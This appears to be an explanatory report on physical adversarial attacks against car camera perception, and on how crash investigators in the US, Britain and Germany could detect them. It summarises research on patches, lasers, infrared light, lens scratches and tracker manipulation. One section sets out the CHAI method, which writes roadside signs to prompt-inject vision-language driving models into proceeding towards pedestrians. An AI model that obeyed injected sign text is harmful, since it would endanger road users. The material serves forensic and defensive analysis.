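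Liu and colleagues report an average success rate of 91.9% for L-HAWK with the laser 50 metres from the car, compared with 59% at 7 metres for TPatch. They drove a car with an ordinary dashcam towards the patch at 5 km/h, from 15 metres away to 1 metre, and ran freely available detectors on the video. The patch had to be much closer to the car than the laser did. In separate tests with a parked car, an attack meant to create a false stop sign had almost no effect when the patch was more than 12 metres ahead.

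The 91.9% also depends on how Liu and colleagues scored the attacks. They filmed each approach for about ten seconds, or 300 frames, and used the success rate in the best run of 50 consecutive frames, which lasts less than two seconds. When they used the best 150 frames instead, hiding attacks still averaged a 98% success rate, but attacks that create a false object dropped to 44%. Two seconds of a false stop sign may well be enough to make a car brake hard, so the shorter measure is still relevant, but it leaves out how well the attack worked during the rest of the approach.

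Both of these averages, and apparently the 91.9% as well, cover only patches tested on the detector they were computed for. Including patches computed for a different detector lowers the average to about 70%. Almost all of the drop comes from the attacks that create an object. Patches computed for either of two YOLO detectors never created a stop sign for Faster R-CNN in the best 50 frames, whereas all of them hid one from it. The colour may have helped hide the sign, since the green laser stripe destroyed the red that detectors associate with a stop sign.

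In further drives at 10 to 50 km/h, Liu and colleagues counted all usable frames. As speed rose, success fell from 100% to 84% for hiding an object and from 85% to 52% for creating one, because the laser was harder to aim at a faster car. The figures for 50 km/h are based on only 25 frames each. None of the tests used a self-driving car, but the team also tried the attack on a small robot that was supposed to detect a stop sign with its own software and stop. They reported an average success rate above 80%.

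After such an attack, the laser is gone but the patch may still be there. Liu and colleagues tested three programs that search images for adversarial patches. The programs detected the patch in fewer than 5% of cases without the laser and in at least 99% of cases with it. Running such a program on photographs taken at the scene afterward could therefore miss the patch. Video from the car at the moment of the attack would be far more informative, because it would show the stripe. Witnesses might also have seen somebody aiming equipment at the road, or security cameras might have recorded it.

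### Light without a printed pattern

Some attacks with light need no patch. Liu and colleagues mention an earlier laser attack that blocked object detection more or less at random, and another that used coloured light to interfere with the recognition of traffic lights. According to *Blinded by the Beam* (Solanki, Amiri and colleagues, 2026), earlier laser attacks needed constant adjustment. The paper presents a static version that does not, along with a defence. A static laser would make an attack easier, since the attacker would not have to follow the car's movements so closely.

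*Remote Perception Attacks against Camera-based Object Recognition Systems and Countermeasures* (2023) describes how a projector can create objects that aren't there, or alter ones that are. The projector shines a pattern straight into the lens, where internal reflections produce a ghost image, like the pale shapes in a photograph taken towards the sun. The attack also exploits automatic exposure, which darkens the whole picture when bright light enters, so the real scene fades and the projected pattern stands out. Another attack, DoubleStar, shines a bright light at each of two side-by-side cameras to falsify the distance that the software calculates from the difference between their images.

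Infrared light is invisible to people, but many camera sensors respond to it unless a filter blocks it. In *Invisible Reflections*, published in 2024, Sato, Bhupathiraju and colleagues reflected infrared laser light off traffic signs, which caused sign recognition to misread them without changing how they looked to people. In tests with four infrared-sensitive cameras, the attack succeeded up to 100% of the time indoors with everything stationary, and at least 80.5% of the time outdoors with the camera in a moving vehicle.

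The attack works only if the camera detects infrared light, so an investigator can rule it out for a car whose camera has an effective infrared filter. Without such a filter, recorded images might show colours on the sign that nobody at the scene remembers, but the sign would carry no trace of the attack.

Some cars could in principle catch a false camera image by comparing it with lidar data. *SoK* (2026), a review of attacks on the perception of automated vehicles, simulates an attack on both sensors at once, combining false lidar signals with infrared interference aimed at the camera. This attack has only been simulated so far, and on a road the attacker would have to make the two deceptions agree. Still, agreement between the sensors cannot completely rule out an attack.

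An attack that uses only light requires a person or equipment within sight of the camera at the right moment. It may leave nothing at the roadside, so investigators would have to rely on stored images and evidence of who was there.

### Scratches, stickers and tape on the camera

An attacker with physical access to the car can alter the camera instead of the scene. Earlier work described by He and colleagues includes placing a translucent printed sticker on the lens and putting an additional lens in front of the camera to distort its distance estimates. Both methods change every image the camera takes and leave an object that a mechanic could find.

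He and colleagues instead used a small scratch on the lens or its protective cover. The scratch has little visible effect in most conditions, but when a compact bright light such as a headlight shines through it, it scatters the light into a streak across the picture. If the light belongs to the vehicle ahead, the streak moves with that vehicle from one image to the next. A model that estimates distance from one image relies on edges, shading and the point where an object meets the road, and the streak interferes with all of these.

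On a public collection of driving images, the streak made target vehicles seem up to 32% closer or 36% further away. At those extremes, a vehicle 50 metres ahead would seem to be 34 or 68 metres away. A car travelling at 90 km/h covers the extra 18 metres in about 0.7 seconds. He and colleagues also found substantial errors, well beyond the normal variation, when they put real scratched covers in front of a real camera. They studied only the perception software, so it's unclear whether a car with tracking or radar would have braked differently.

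The attacker in this study needs time alone with the car and approximate knowledge of its camera and software. The scratch works only for vehicles that appear in roughly the same part of the image. But it keeps working without further action on any road where a suitable light appears in the right place, so someone could have made it weeks before the crash and hundreds of kilometres away.

A deliberate scratch resembles ordinary wear, and the streak it produces resembles the flare from a dirty or damaged lens. Mistaking an accidental scratch for an attack is at least as likely in practice, because many cars must have accidental scratches in front of their cameras and some of these will produce streaks too. A scratch together with a wrong distance estimate could explain why a car crashed without showing that anyone tampered with it. Cleaning or replacing the windscreen or camera cover after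 the crash could destroy the evidence.

In August 2026, researchers from Munich presented a perspective-shift attack, in which tape over a camera or lidar sensor misleads the vehicle. Laskov (2026), in *Hacking self-driving cars by applying patches*, points out that both sensors are accessible from outside and that drivers rarely check them. His short account includes no measurements, so it can't be used to compare the attack with a scratch. Tape should be easier to recognize as an attack than a scratch, at least while it is in place, because it has few innocent explanations. If it came off in the crash, it might have left residue on the sensor.

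### Written words that a model obeys

Researchers have begun to use vision-language models, which take images and text together and answer in words, to make driving decisions. These models can reason about unusual scenes that conventional software has no category for. They can also read, which makes a different kind of attack possible. If a model treats the text on a roadside sign as an instruction, an attacker may be able to influence the car's driving just by writing a sign.

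In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) developed a two-stage method for finding signs that have this effect. The attacker must be able to send images to the model and observe its answers, and must know the task and the standing instructions that the developers have given it. The attacker does not need access to the inside of the model.

In the first stage, a second language model generates short commands. The attacker inserts each one into several pictures as a plain sign and asks the target model what the vehicle should do. The attacker then feeds the results back to the second model to generate better commands. This produces a short list of commands with a good chance of success.

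The second stage searches for the best combination of phrase and appearance. It draws combinations at random, tests them, keeps the most successful and makes similar ones more likely in the next round. It scores each combination over a set of images, because the attacker can't know exactly which image the vehicle will take. Averaging over many views serves the same purpose for a printed pattern.

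The driving test used DriveLM, a system that asks a vision-language model a series of questions about the scene before choosing an action. Burbano and colleagues put DriveLM's questions to GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, and to InternVL, an openly available one. They digitally added the signs to pictures from a public collection of street scenes. GPT-4o chose the attacker's intended action in 81.8% of cases, and in 81.9% of cases on pictures that the search had not used.

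The sign's effect was much less clear for InternVL, which gave the attacker's answer on the unused pictures 51% of the time with the sign and 33% of the time without it. GPT-4o gave that answer only 2% of the time without a sign. Burbano and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o is more vulnerable because it reads text better. If so, making a model better at reading real traffic signs could also make it easier to mislead with false instructions.

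Colour had a surprisingly large effect. In one scene with pedestrians on a crossing, GPT-4o correctly decided to stop despite a sign telling the car to go on, but it decided to drive on when the same word appeared in different colours. In tests where the attacker wanted the car to proceed, plain signs with phrases from the list succeeded in 66% of cases, and the full search over phrases and colours raised this to 84%. The method's formal description also includes font, size and position, but the experiments varied only the wording and colours.

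Burbano and colleagues tested printed signs on a small robot car with another robot standing in its way. GPT-4o decided to continue in 88% of cases with the sign on the other robot and 93% with the sign beside it, compared with 4% without a sign. InternVL's rates were 54% and 42%, compared with 17% without a sign. These results show that the effect persists when the signs are printed and the lighting changes. The researchers did not test a production car or a model trained specifically for driving, and a car might have other safeguards, such as an emergency braking system that works independently of the language model.

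In one answer from the robot test, GPT-4o correctly described the sign and noted that moving forward could cause a collision, but then took the sign to mean that it was safe to proceed. Unlike when an attack hides a stop sign, the system could therefore identify every object correctly and the car could still drive into one of them. An investigator who checked only for missed or false objects would find nothing wrong.

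An attack with a written sign could leave two traces, the sign itself and the model's written explanation, if the vehicle stores it. Anyone who knows the language can read the sign, but the attacker could use a removable display and take it away. Signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English also worked in the examples that Burbano and colleagues show, so a witness might remember a sign without having understood it. An explanation that mentions the sign would be a valuable lead, but the reasons in a language model's output are not always what determined its answer, so investigators would need to confirm the explanation by testing the model without the sign.

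Developers can't solve the problem by making vehicles ignore text. Burbano and colleagues point out that a car would then fail to respond to a road worker holding up a handwritten sign, for example. Intent is also harder to judge when a sign misleads a passing car, because its text may have been a sensible instruction to the people it addressed, such as visitors to a building site.

*SceneTAP*, an earlier method from 2025, also places misleading text in a scene, but designs it for a single image. When Burbano and colleagues tested it on DriveLM, it succeeded in roughly half of the cases. In another task, where a drone had to choose a safe roof to land on, they found that signs designed for a single image worked better on that image than signs designed for many, but worse on new ones. Weaker performance on new images would matter on a road, where the image keeps changing.

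Patterns without words can also direct a vehicle. *Beyond Crash* (2026) presents JackZebra, an attack in which the attacker drives ahead of a vehicle that steers by camera and shows it a series of computed patterns on a display, each meant to produce a particular driving response. The attacker adjusts the patterns to the vehicle's reactions to lead the vehicle to a chosen destination while both vehicles obey the traffic rules. The paper reports success in simulation and on a physical test platform.

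This kind of hijacking could end without a crash, or with one far from where the first pattern appeared. The attacker can switch off the display and drive away, so photographs of the crash site might show nothing relevant. Video of the whole journey would be more useful, especially if it shows the same vehicle staying ahead through several turns.

### Means, failures and traces

| Means | Failure caused | Trace left |
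|---|---|---|
| Sticker or poster on or near a sign | The software misses or misreads a sign, or reports a false one | The sticker or poster, or adhesive residue |
| Pattern on the road surface | The detected lane shifts, or the software misjudges distance | A mark that resembles dirt, a repair or a road marking |
| Pattern on another vehicle | The software misses the vehicle or misjudges its distance | The pattern, if the vehicle is still there; otherwise only video |
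| Patch with sound (TPatch) | The software misses, mislabels or invents an object | A harmless-looking patch; distorted images in stored video |
| Patch with laser (L-HAWK) | The software misses, mislabels or invents an object | A harmless-looking patch; a coloured stripe in stored video |
| Laser, projected or infrared light alone | The software misreads signs or traffic lights, or misses or invents objects | Usually nothing at the scene; odd colours or shapes in stored video |
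| Scratch on the lens or its cover | The software misjudges distance | Apparent wear; streaks in stored video when bright lights are in view |
| Sticker, extra lens or tape on a sensor | The software mislabels objects or misjudges distance, depending on the attack | The added object, or residue on the sensor |
| Written words (CHAI) | The model makes an unsafe decision, even if it detects every object | A readable sign, unless someone removed it; the model's explanation, if stored |
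| Patterns on a display ahead (JackZebra) | The vehicle follows a route that the attacker chooses | Video of the journey; the display itself leaves with the attacker |

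## What the attacks do to complete driving systems

Most of the success rates so far describe a perception model's output on single images, which researchers call frame-level success. System-level success means that the attack changes what the complete system shows the driver or how the car moves. The two rates can differ greatly. If a pattern hides a stop sign in half of the frames, the car may still respond to the sign on every approach, because it needs to detect the sign in only some of the remaining frames.

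### Between a wrong frame and a wrong manoeuvre

Tracking software keeps an object on record through brief misses, but it usually starts a record only after the detector has found the object in several consecutive frames. A false object that appears in one frame therefore never reaches the planner. *ControlLoc* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a study of attacks on tracking, cites an earlier finding that an attack on detection alone must succeed in at least 98% of 60 consecutive frames to affect the tracked objects significantly. At 20 frames per second, the detector can find the object at most once in three seconds for the attack to meet that threshold.

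Radar or lidar can correct some camera errors by confirming that something solid is ahead, but neither helps much in reading a sign. A stored map is more useful for checking signs, because it can include a stop sign that the camera misses. However, Wang and colleagues found no evidence that 12 of the 13 brands with sign recognition use anything except the camera to read signs.

The driver is the last safeguard in a car with driver assistance, and the hardest to include in a test. Nearly all the published figures leave out the driver's response. *METADV* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a test platform that records when human drivers take over from a system under attack, but the short paper gives no results.

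### Four production cars

Early demonstrations on production cars typically involved a single model. In 2020, researchers at the security company McAfee reported that a small alteration to a 35 mph sign made the Mobileye camera in a 2016 Tesla read it as 85 mph. FTE, the 2022 attack on sign recognition, succeeded on one car of an unnamed model. Sato, Yue and colleagues tested an appearing attack on one Tesla model in *Intriguing Properties of Diffusion Models* (2024). According to Wang and colleagues, the last two teams each tried their attack only once. Such a test can show that an attack is possible on one car, but it gives little evidence of whether the attack would work on other models.

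Wang and colleagues published the first large-scale test in February 2025. They borrowed or rented four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years, which they call C1 to C4 without saying which is which. C1 recognizes stop signs, C3 and C4 recognize speed limit signs, and C2 recognizes both, so there were five functions to attack.

Wang and colleagues selected three hiding attacks that had already transferred between models in physical tests: RP2, FTE and the hiding attack from *Seeing Isn't Believing* (SIB). None of the original teams had released their code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt the attacks with the teams' advice. On the models from the original papers, the rebuilt RP2 and FTE performed about as well as the originals, and the rebuilt SIB performed better. Wang and colleagues computed each attack on two surrogate models, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, which gave 30 combinations across five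 functions.

The tests took place on the roof of an empty parking structure on sunny afternoons. For each combination, the team drove towards the altered sign three times at 5 mph, from about 50 metres away. An attack counted as successful if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it, which is before passing a stop sign and while passing a 25 mph sign. The cars displayed the unaltered signs in every run.

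Only 2 of the 30 combinations (6.67%) succeeded. Both hid the stop sign from C2 in all three runs. The other 28 failed in all three runs.

| Attack | Transfer success in the original paper | Successful combinations on production cars |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 1 of 10 (C2, stop sign, computed on Faster R-CNN) |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 (C2, stop sign, computed on YOLOv5) |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |
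| Average | 51.6% | 6.67% |

The attack with the highest transfer rate in its original paper had no effect on any of the four cars, while the one with the lowest rate fooled C2 every time. A high transfer rate between research models is therefore a poor predictor of whether a pattern will work on a particular car. The choice of surrogate mattered just as much. RP2 hid the stop sign from C2 when computed on Faster R-CNN but failed when computed on YOLOv5, while SIB worked when computed on YOLOv5 but failed when computed on Faster R-CNN.

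Three runs per combination are too few to rule out moderate success for any single combination, because an attack that works half the time would still fail all three runs in one case out of eight. The 84 failed runs together are stronger evidence. If each had had even a 4% chance of success, independently of the others, the probability of at least one success would have been about 97%.

Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That seems high, because the figure counts all the sales of five brands, while the team tested one model from each of four brands. A manufacturer may well use different cameras and software in different models.

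An attack counted as successful in these tests if an icon was missing from a display. Nobody tested whether any of the cars would have braked for the sign, so the two successful attacks show only that sign recognition failed.

### How a car remembers a sign

Wang and colleagues suspected that spatial memorization, the design in which a car stores a detected sign until it has passed the sign's position, was part of the explanation. To test for it, they parked each car, showed it a roadside sign for one or three seconds and then hid it. After waiting 20, 40 or 60 seconds, they drove past where the sign had been.

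If C2 had stored a stop sign, its display would keep showing the sign during the wait and clear it once the car had passed the spot. A stored speed limit would appear only after the car had passed the spot. C2, C3 and C4 behaved this way in every run, even after a minute without a sign, which is far longer than ordinary tracking would have kept the sign. C1 did not store the stop sign in any run.

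With this design, a hiding attack has to keep working for the whole approach, because once the pattern fails for long enough for the software to store the sign, hiding it closer in has no effect. One second was long enough in the tests, and Wang and colleagues did not try anything shorter. The same design helps an appearing attack, since a false sign that the software accepts once can stay on the display until the car has passed the sign's supposed position.

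Spatial memorization can't be the whole explanation, though. C1 resisted all six attacks on its stop sign function without it, and C2, the only car the attacks fooled, has it. The patterns probably had little effect on C1's detector, which would be an ordinary failure of transfer. Wang and colleagues call memorization only one potential major factor, and they could not inspect the cars' software.

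### Scoring a whole approach

Researchers have usually reported the average success rate over all frames, which can differ from the success rate against the whole system. Wang and colleagues illustrate this by dividing a car's approach to a sign into two halves. A hiding attack that fails in every frame of the first half and succeeds in every frame of the second has an average success rate of 50%. But a car with spatial memorization stores the sign in the first half and displays it every time, so the system-level success rate is 0%. An appearing attack with the same frame-level results would have a system-level success rate of 100%.

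A simple calculation shows how quickly the two kinds of attack diverge. Suppose a car has ten separate chances to detect and store a sign on its approach, and the outcomes are independent. A hiding attack that succeeds at each moment with a probability of 90% must succeed at all ten:

$$0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$$

An appearing attack needs to succeed only once. Even if its chance at each moment is just 10%, the chance of at least one success is

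$$1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 0.65$$

The attack with a 90% chance of working at each moment therefore fools the system in 35% of approaches, and the one with a 10% chance fools it in 65%.

Consecutive frames from a real camera are not independent, because they show nearly the same pattern from nearly the same distance in the same light. An attack that works in one frame will probably work in the next. If the ten outcomes were always identical, the hiding attack would succeed in 90% of approaches and the appearing attack in 10%. The true figures should lie between these and the figures for independent frames. On the production cars, each combination either always worked or never did, which suggests that outcomes depended far more on the pattern and the car than on chance from frame to frame.

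Wang and colleagues turned the idea into two measures that researchers can calculate from ordinary frame-level tests. They take the distance $d$ over which the software normally detects the sign and divide it into $n$ equal stretches. The average success rate in stretch $i$ is $f_{\mathrm{HA}}^{i}$ for a hiding attack and $f_{\mathrm{AA}}^{i}$ for an appearing attack. If the car travels at speed $v$ and the software needs a time $t$ to store a sign, the car covers a distance $vt$ in that time. It therefore has $d/(vt)$ chances to store the sign on the whole approach, or $d/(nvt)$ in each stretch. The system-level success rates are

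$$\mathrm{SysHA} = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \left(f_{\mathrm{HA}}^{i}\right)^{\frac{d}{nvt}}$$

$$\mathrm{SysAA} = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n} \left(1 - f_{\mathrm{AA}}^{i}\right)^{\frac{d}{nvt}}$$

where $\prod$ means that the terms for all the stretches are multiplied together. A single stretch in which a hiding attack never works makes SysHA zero. Multiplying the terms treats the chances as independent, so the formulas probably make hiding look somewhat harder, and appearing somewhat easier, than they are.

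Even white-box attacks on research models had lower success rates under these measures. Printed and tested outdoors over 30 metres, RP2 hid the stop sign in 57% of frames on average, but its SysHA was 6.6%. It worked almost perfectly beyond 20 metres but in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres. By the same comparison, FTE fell from 47.5% to 5.2%, and SIB from 87% to 45%. When the team tested the three attacks on six other models, the average fell from 39% to about 13%, which is closer to the 6.67% on the production cars.

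These percentages are averages over speeds of 25 to 35 mph and storage times of up to one second, and they depend heavily on both. At 35 mph, SIB's results give a SysHA of 74% with a storage time of one second, but only 22% with a storage time of 0.2 seconds. Nobody outside the manufacturers knows the actual storage time for a given car.

The slow tests of production cars on the parking roof may have understated what hiding attacks can do on a road, because a slower car has more chances to detect the sign. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres at 5 mph but about 3 seconds at 35 mph, so it has seven times as many chances at the lower speed. With a storage time of one second, the formula gives SIB a SysHA of 12% at 5 mph and 74% at 35 mph. Motion blur and vibration might offset some of this difference by weakening the pattern at higher speeds.

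Appearing attacks did much better on these measures. In white-box tests, SIB's hiding attack succeeded in about three times as many frames as its appearing attack, but at system level the appearing attack succeeded 88% of the time and the hiding attack 45%. On the six other models, these system-level rates were 64% and 12%. Adding the nested design, which combines a long-range pattern with a short-range one, to an RP2 appearing attack raised frame-level success by 22 percentage points. System-level success rose only from 98.2% to 100%, because the attack without it already succeeded at some point on nearly every approach.

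Attacks that make the software misread one sign as another are harder to evaluate. Suppose a car first reads a sign correctly as 25 mph and then misreads it as 45. If the later reading replaces the stored one, the driver gets the wrong limit; otherwise the attack fails. Wang and colleagues left it to future work to determine which design commercial cars use.

### Attacking the tracker

A driving system's memory protects it from brief errors, but an attacker can also use that memory to make a brief error last. Ma and colleagues designed ControlLoc to exploit vehicle tracking in this way.

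An attack that Ma and colleagues call a move-in attack can make a parked car appear to be moving into the lane, and the automated car may brake hard in response. The attack briefly makes the detector place the parked car's box slightly nearer the lane and suppresses the correct box. The shifted box is close enough to the old position for the tracker to match the two, so the tracker records the parked car as moving sideways. The attack then hides the parked car for a few frames, during which the tracker, as designed, keeps the record and moves it along at the false speed. When the detector finds the parked car in its true position again, the record has drifted too far away to match, and the planner receives a record of a vehicle moving into the lane. In a move-out attack, a vehicle ahead appears to move aside, and the automated car may drive into it.

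The attack needs a display rather than a printed pattern, because the image has to change from one frame to the next. Ma and colleagues hid the few frames they needed in an ordinary advertising video shown on a monitor at the back of a vehicle. The attacker also needs white-box access to the detector and some knowledge of how the tracker matches boxes.

The ControlLoc attack succeeded in 98.1% of cases across four detectors and four trackers, in tests on recorded driving clips with the patch added digitally. An attack counted as successful if the tracker could no longer match the vehicle's true bounding box to any existing record. ControlLoc needed 2.8 frames on average, compared with about 60 for an attack on detection alone.

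The team then drove towards a real vehicle carrying the monitor and filmed it, recording five videos for each of 72 combinations of position, light and background. They ran the videos through the detector and tracker from Baidu's Apollo. The attack succeeded in 79% of cases overall, and in 87% on a cloudy day, 77% in sunshine and 73% at night. An earlier attack of the same type never worked in these conditions.

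Ma and colleagues ran the complete Apollo system in a simulator, feeding it false vehicle movements modelled on those measured in the outdoor tests rather than showing it the patch. The simulated car collided in about 72% of move-out runs. It made unnecessary emergency stops in 96.3% of move-in runs according to the paper's summary, but 82.9% according to its detailed results, and the paper does not explain the difference. Without an attack, the car neither collided nor made unnecessary emergency stops.

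Speed affected the two attacks in opposite ways. At low speeds, the false movement often ended before the car reached the vehicle ahead, so the car had time to recover and avoid a collision. At high speeds, the car sometimes passed the parked vehicle before the false record had moved far enough into its path to trigger braking.

When Apollo used lidar as its main sensor, lidar could often correct the error. When the camera was the main sensor and lidar supported it, the attack still worked in 76.8% of runs. A second sensor therefore offers little protection if the software gives priority to the camera when the two disagree. Checks for implausible movement also performed badly, because it is normal for a car to drift into a lane. One such check missed the attack in 98.8% of cases.

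Ma and colleagues did not test a commercial system. They mention Tesla's short-term memory for hidden objects as a possible weak point, but an attacker would need to know the car's detector to use ControlLoc in its current form. The results show that tracking is not a reliable defence against an attacker who knows the system, but they don't establish that cars on the road are vulnerable to the attack.

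### Errors in following distance

In tests on OpenPilot by Chen and colleagues, one attack shifted the estimated distance to the vehicle ahead by an average of 34 metres when that vehicle was within 20 metres, but by only about 8 metres when it was 20 to 80 metres away. They suggest that the attack is stronger at close range because the vehicle and the perturbation fill more of the image.

CAP-Attack, which was designed for driving, carries its pattern over from one frame to the next and adjusts it as the vehicle ahead changes position and size. It caused an average error of 30 metres in the estimated distance to that vehicle when the vehicle was within 20 metres, and of 6 to 7 metres when it was farther away.

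The errors made the vehicle ahead seem further away than it was. If it is 20 metres away but seems to be 54, a system set to keep a gap of 30 metres will speed up when it should slow down. As the following car closes in, the pattern fills more of the image, so a moderate error at 40 metres could become a severe one at 15.

That last step is only a plausible extension of the results, because no car was driving. Chen and colleagues changed pixels in recorded video, so the false distances did not affect the next frame. Changing pixels directly also gives an attacker far more control than a printed pattern on a real vehicle would. The 34 metres are best read as a measure of how sensitive the model is, not as a forecast of what a driver would experience.

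The attempts to protect the model had drawbacks. Training it on a mixture of attacked images reduced its distance error within 20 metres from 34 to 6 metres. But on images with random noise, the retrained model underestimated the distance to vehicles 60 to 80 metres ahead by 43 metres on average. A car with that model might brake hard for a distant vehicle even without an attack. Repairing each image with a generative model worked about as well at close range, but took one to two seconds per image, which is far too slow for driving.

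### What the results imply for a crash

The low success rate on production cars suggests that these attacks rarely cause crashes. Someone who copied a published pattern onto a sign would most likely have no effect on a car. Even if the attack worked, a crash would still require an inattentive driver and traffic in the wrong place. Investigators therefore have good reason to look for ordinary causes first. However, how often attacks cause crashes also depends on how many people attempt them, which none of these tests measured.

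The complete success on C2 shows that such a crash is possible. Two of the six patterns tried on its stop sign function worked, so an attacker with access to that model could have found a working one after a few drives. Other cars with the same camera and software would probably fail at the same sign in similar conditions. If one of them ran the stop sign, the figure to start from would be the three successes out of three on its own model, and the 6.67% average over four different cars would be nearly irrelevant. For C1, the starting figure would be zero successes out of eighteen.

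The average also doesn't cover appearing attacks, because Wang and colleagues tested only hiding attacks on the production cars. If their formulas are even roughly right, a false sign needs to fool a car for only a second or less when the car uses spatial memorization. A car whose driver assistance system brakes for signs might then slow down where it has no reason to, and the car behind could hit it. Investigators therefore can't use the low average success rate to rule out an attack as the cause of such a crash.

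## Who investigates a crash, and how perception failures have been traced so far

Nobody in the United States has the specific job of determining whether an attack caused a crash. Several bodies may investigate a serious crash at the same time, each asking a different question and having different access to the evidence.

| Who investigates | Main question | Access to evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Police and prosecutors | Did anyone commit an offence? | The scene, soon after the crash; search warrants |
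| National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) | What was the probable cause, and how can others prevent a repeat? | First claim on wreckage and witnesses among federal agencies; subpoenas |
| NHTSA | Does the vehicle or its equipment have a safety defect? | Compulsory crash reports and information requests |
| Manufacturer | Why did the product behave as it did? | Its own software and test results, and any data the car transmitted |
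| Insurers | Who has to pay? | The policyholder's cooperation, and often the damaged car |
| Civil courts | Is anyone liable for the harm? | Documents and data that each side must hand over before trial |

Suppose a sticker on a stop sign fools a car under Level 2 control while the driver is looking at a phone. Police may suspect both the driver and whoever put up the sticker of offences. The NTSB could name both people's actions as causes. NHTSA would mainly want to know whether other cars of the same model have the same weakness. Even a weakness that only an attacker would exploit can lead to a recall. In 2015, Fiat Chrysler recalled about 1.4 million vehicles after two researchers took remote control of a Jeep, although the company knew of no injuries from such an attack.

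Police usually arrive first, and their photographs may be the only record of the roadside that later investigators have. An officer who finds a distracted driver has little reason to photograph a sticker from the height of the car's camera. Getting data from the car takes longer. An event data recorder stores a few seconds of data around a crash, and federal law treats that data as the property of the car's owner or lessee, so police generally need that person's consent or a court's authorization.

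### The safety board and the hand-over to the FBI

The NTSB investigates only a small selection of road crashes. Under its rules, as reproduced by FindLaw, it has the first right to examine the wreckage and interview witnesses, ahead of other federal agencies. It alone decides when and how anyone tests the evidence, which matters for evidence that is easily lost, such as a scratch on a camera cover. Other agencies can take part and exchange information with the board but have no say in its decision about probable cause.

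The NTSB's investigations are fact-finding proceedings that do not determine anyone's rights or liabilities, a principle stated in the 2006 edition of its rules that still applies. People who sue for damages cannot use the board's report as evidence under federal law, though they can use factual reports by its staff. A victim's lawyer who wanted to prove an attack would therefore need experts to establish the cause again in court.

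Manufacturers often take part in NTSB investigations because they understand their own data best. In return, they must not publish information about the crash without the board's approval. In April 2018, the board removed Tesla from its investigation of a fatal Autopilot crash in Mountain View, California, after the company released details early.

Under the U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation*, the NTSB must give up its investigative priority to the FBI if the Attorney General, after consulting the head of the NTSB, determines that circumstances "reasonably indicate" that an intentional criminal act may have caused the accident. The board can still continue its own investigation. Even before such a determination, if a federal law enforcement agency suspects such an act and notifies the board, the Code requires the board to make sure that evidence of the crime is preserved.

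The standard of proof for handing over a case is low, since the act only has to be a possible cause of the crash. But the act must also be intentional and criminal, and a pattern alone may not prove that. The NTSB might therefore keep a case even after finding that a pattern caused the software's error.

The NTSB does not investigate most crashes. Local police investigate these crashes and any suspected attack, and may ask the FBI for help. Whether they ask will depend largely on whether someone at the scene recognizes that an odd-looking sign could matter.

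### What NHTSA can demand

NHTSA can order manufacturers to answer questions and hand over documents even if no one suspects a crime. In a July 2026 letter about FSD, NHTSA warned Tesla that a late or incomplete answer could bring penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day, capped at about $139 million for a related series of violations.

The letter covers crashes in reduced visibility in which FSD was engaged at any time from 15 seconds before the crash until the crash ended. For each, NHTSA asked for the software version, the speed at impact, and the number and timing of warnings about poor visibility. It also asked for available video with and without the software's annotations, recordings of messages between the car's components, a recreation of the driver's display, and a rendering of the system's planned path.

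Much of what NHTSA requested would also help someone checking for an attack. The plain video could show a pattern or a coloured stripe, and the annotated version could show whether the software missed an object at that moment. The planned path could show how the error affected the driving. NHTSA did not specifically request an examination of the roadside for altered objects.

NHTSA's standing order on crash reporting requires companies to report certain crashes within five days of receiving notice of them, according to NHTSA. The reports contain only basic information, and NHTSA uses them to choose which crashes to follow up.

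That notice can come weeks after a crash, as it did for two fatal crashes in 2024 involving BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free driver assistance system. Ford learned of the first, in San Antonio, two weeks later from a social media post, and of the second, in Philadelphia, a month later when NTSB investigators contacted the company. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* cites these delays from the NTSB's investigation, which found that Ford had not designed its data transmission to report crashes. Anyone who had put a poster beside the road could have removed it before Ford knew about the crash.

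In both crashes, the cars failed to stop for stationary vehicles. The NTSB (2026) concluded that the drivers' overreliance on the system contributed to both. *Highway Investigation Report HIR-26-02* (NTSB, 2026) lists safety issues including alcohol-impaired driving, weak driver monitoring and the absence of federal requirements for recording data. These conclusions explain why the drivers didn't prevent the crashes, but they don't show whether something unusual in the scene also affected the cameras.

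In August 2025, NHTSA also opened an audit into whether Tesla files its crash reports on time. NHTSA's *Compliance with Standing General Order 2021-01 Reporting Requirements* (2025) describes the audit, which covers about 2.6 million vehicles.

### Great Britain and Germany

Great Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 covers vehicles that the government has authorized as self-driving. Each authorized vehicle has an "authorized self-driving entity", a company that is responsible for how the vehicle drives. While the vehicle drives itself, the person in the driving seat is generally immune from prosecution for how it drives. A car with only driver assistance stays under ordinary traffic law, and its driver remains responsible.

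The Act separates regulation from the investigation of incidents. The regulator can demand information from the companies, and a company that withholds safety information or gives false information can commit an offence. Inspectors investigate incidents to reduce future risks, not to establish blame. They can enter premises, collect evidence and require people to provide information. In 2025, the government said it aimed to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027, so there is no body of completed investigations to judge the system by.

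If someone in England or Wales deliberately altered a road sign, police could investigate under the Road Traffic Act 1988. The Act makes it an offence to interfere intentionally with traffic equipment, or to put something on or over a road, without lawful authority or reasonable cause, if the danger would be obvious to a reasonable person. Whether a small sticker meets that test is debatable, since most people would expect a driver to read the sign anyway. But courts must also consider what the accused knew, so evidence that the person had tested the sticker on the same model of car could be decisive.

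Under Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer generally has to compensate the victims, who can therefore be paid before anyone has settled the technical cause. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer or an attacker. This might give it a strong financial reason to pay for a technical investigation that the police consider unnecessary.

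Germany has no counterpart to the NTSB for road crashes and relies more on prosecutors and on legal requirements to store data. Cars with highly automated functions must record the time and position when control passes between the driver and the system, and authorities that prosecute traffic offences can demand these records. The keeper of a vehicle that drives without a human driver must also store data about crashes and near-crashes, which the Federal Motor Transport Authority can request.

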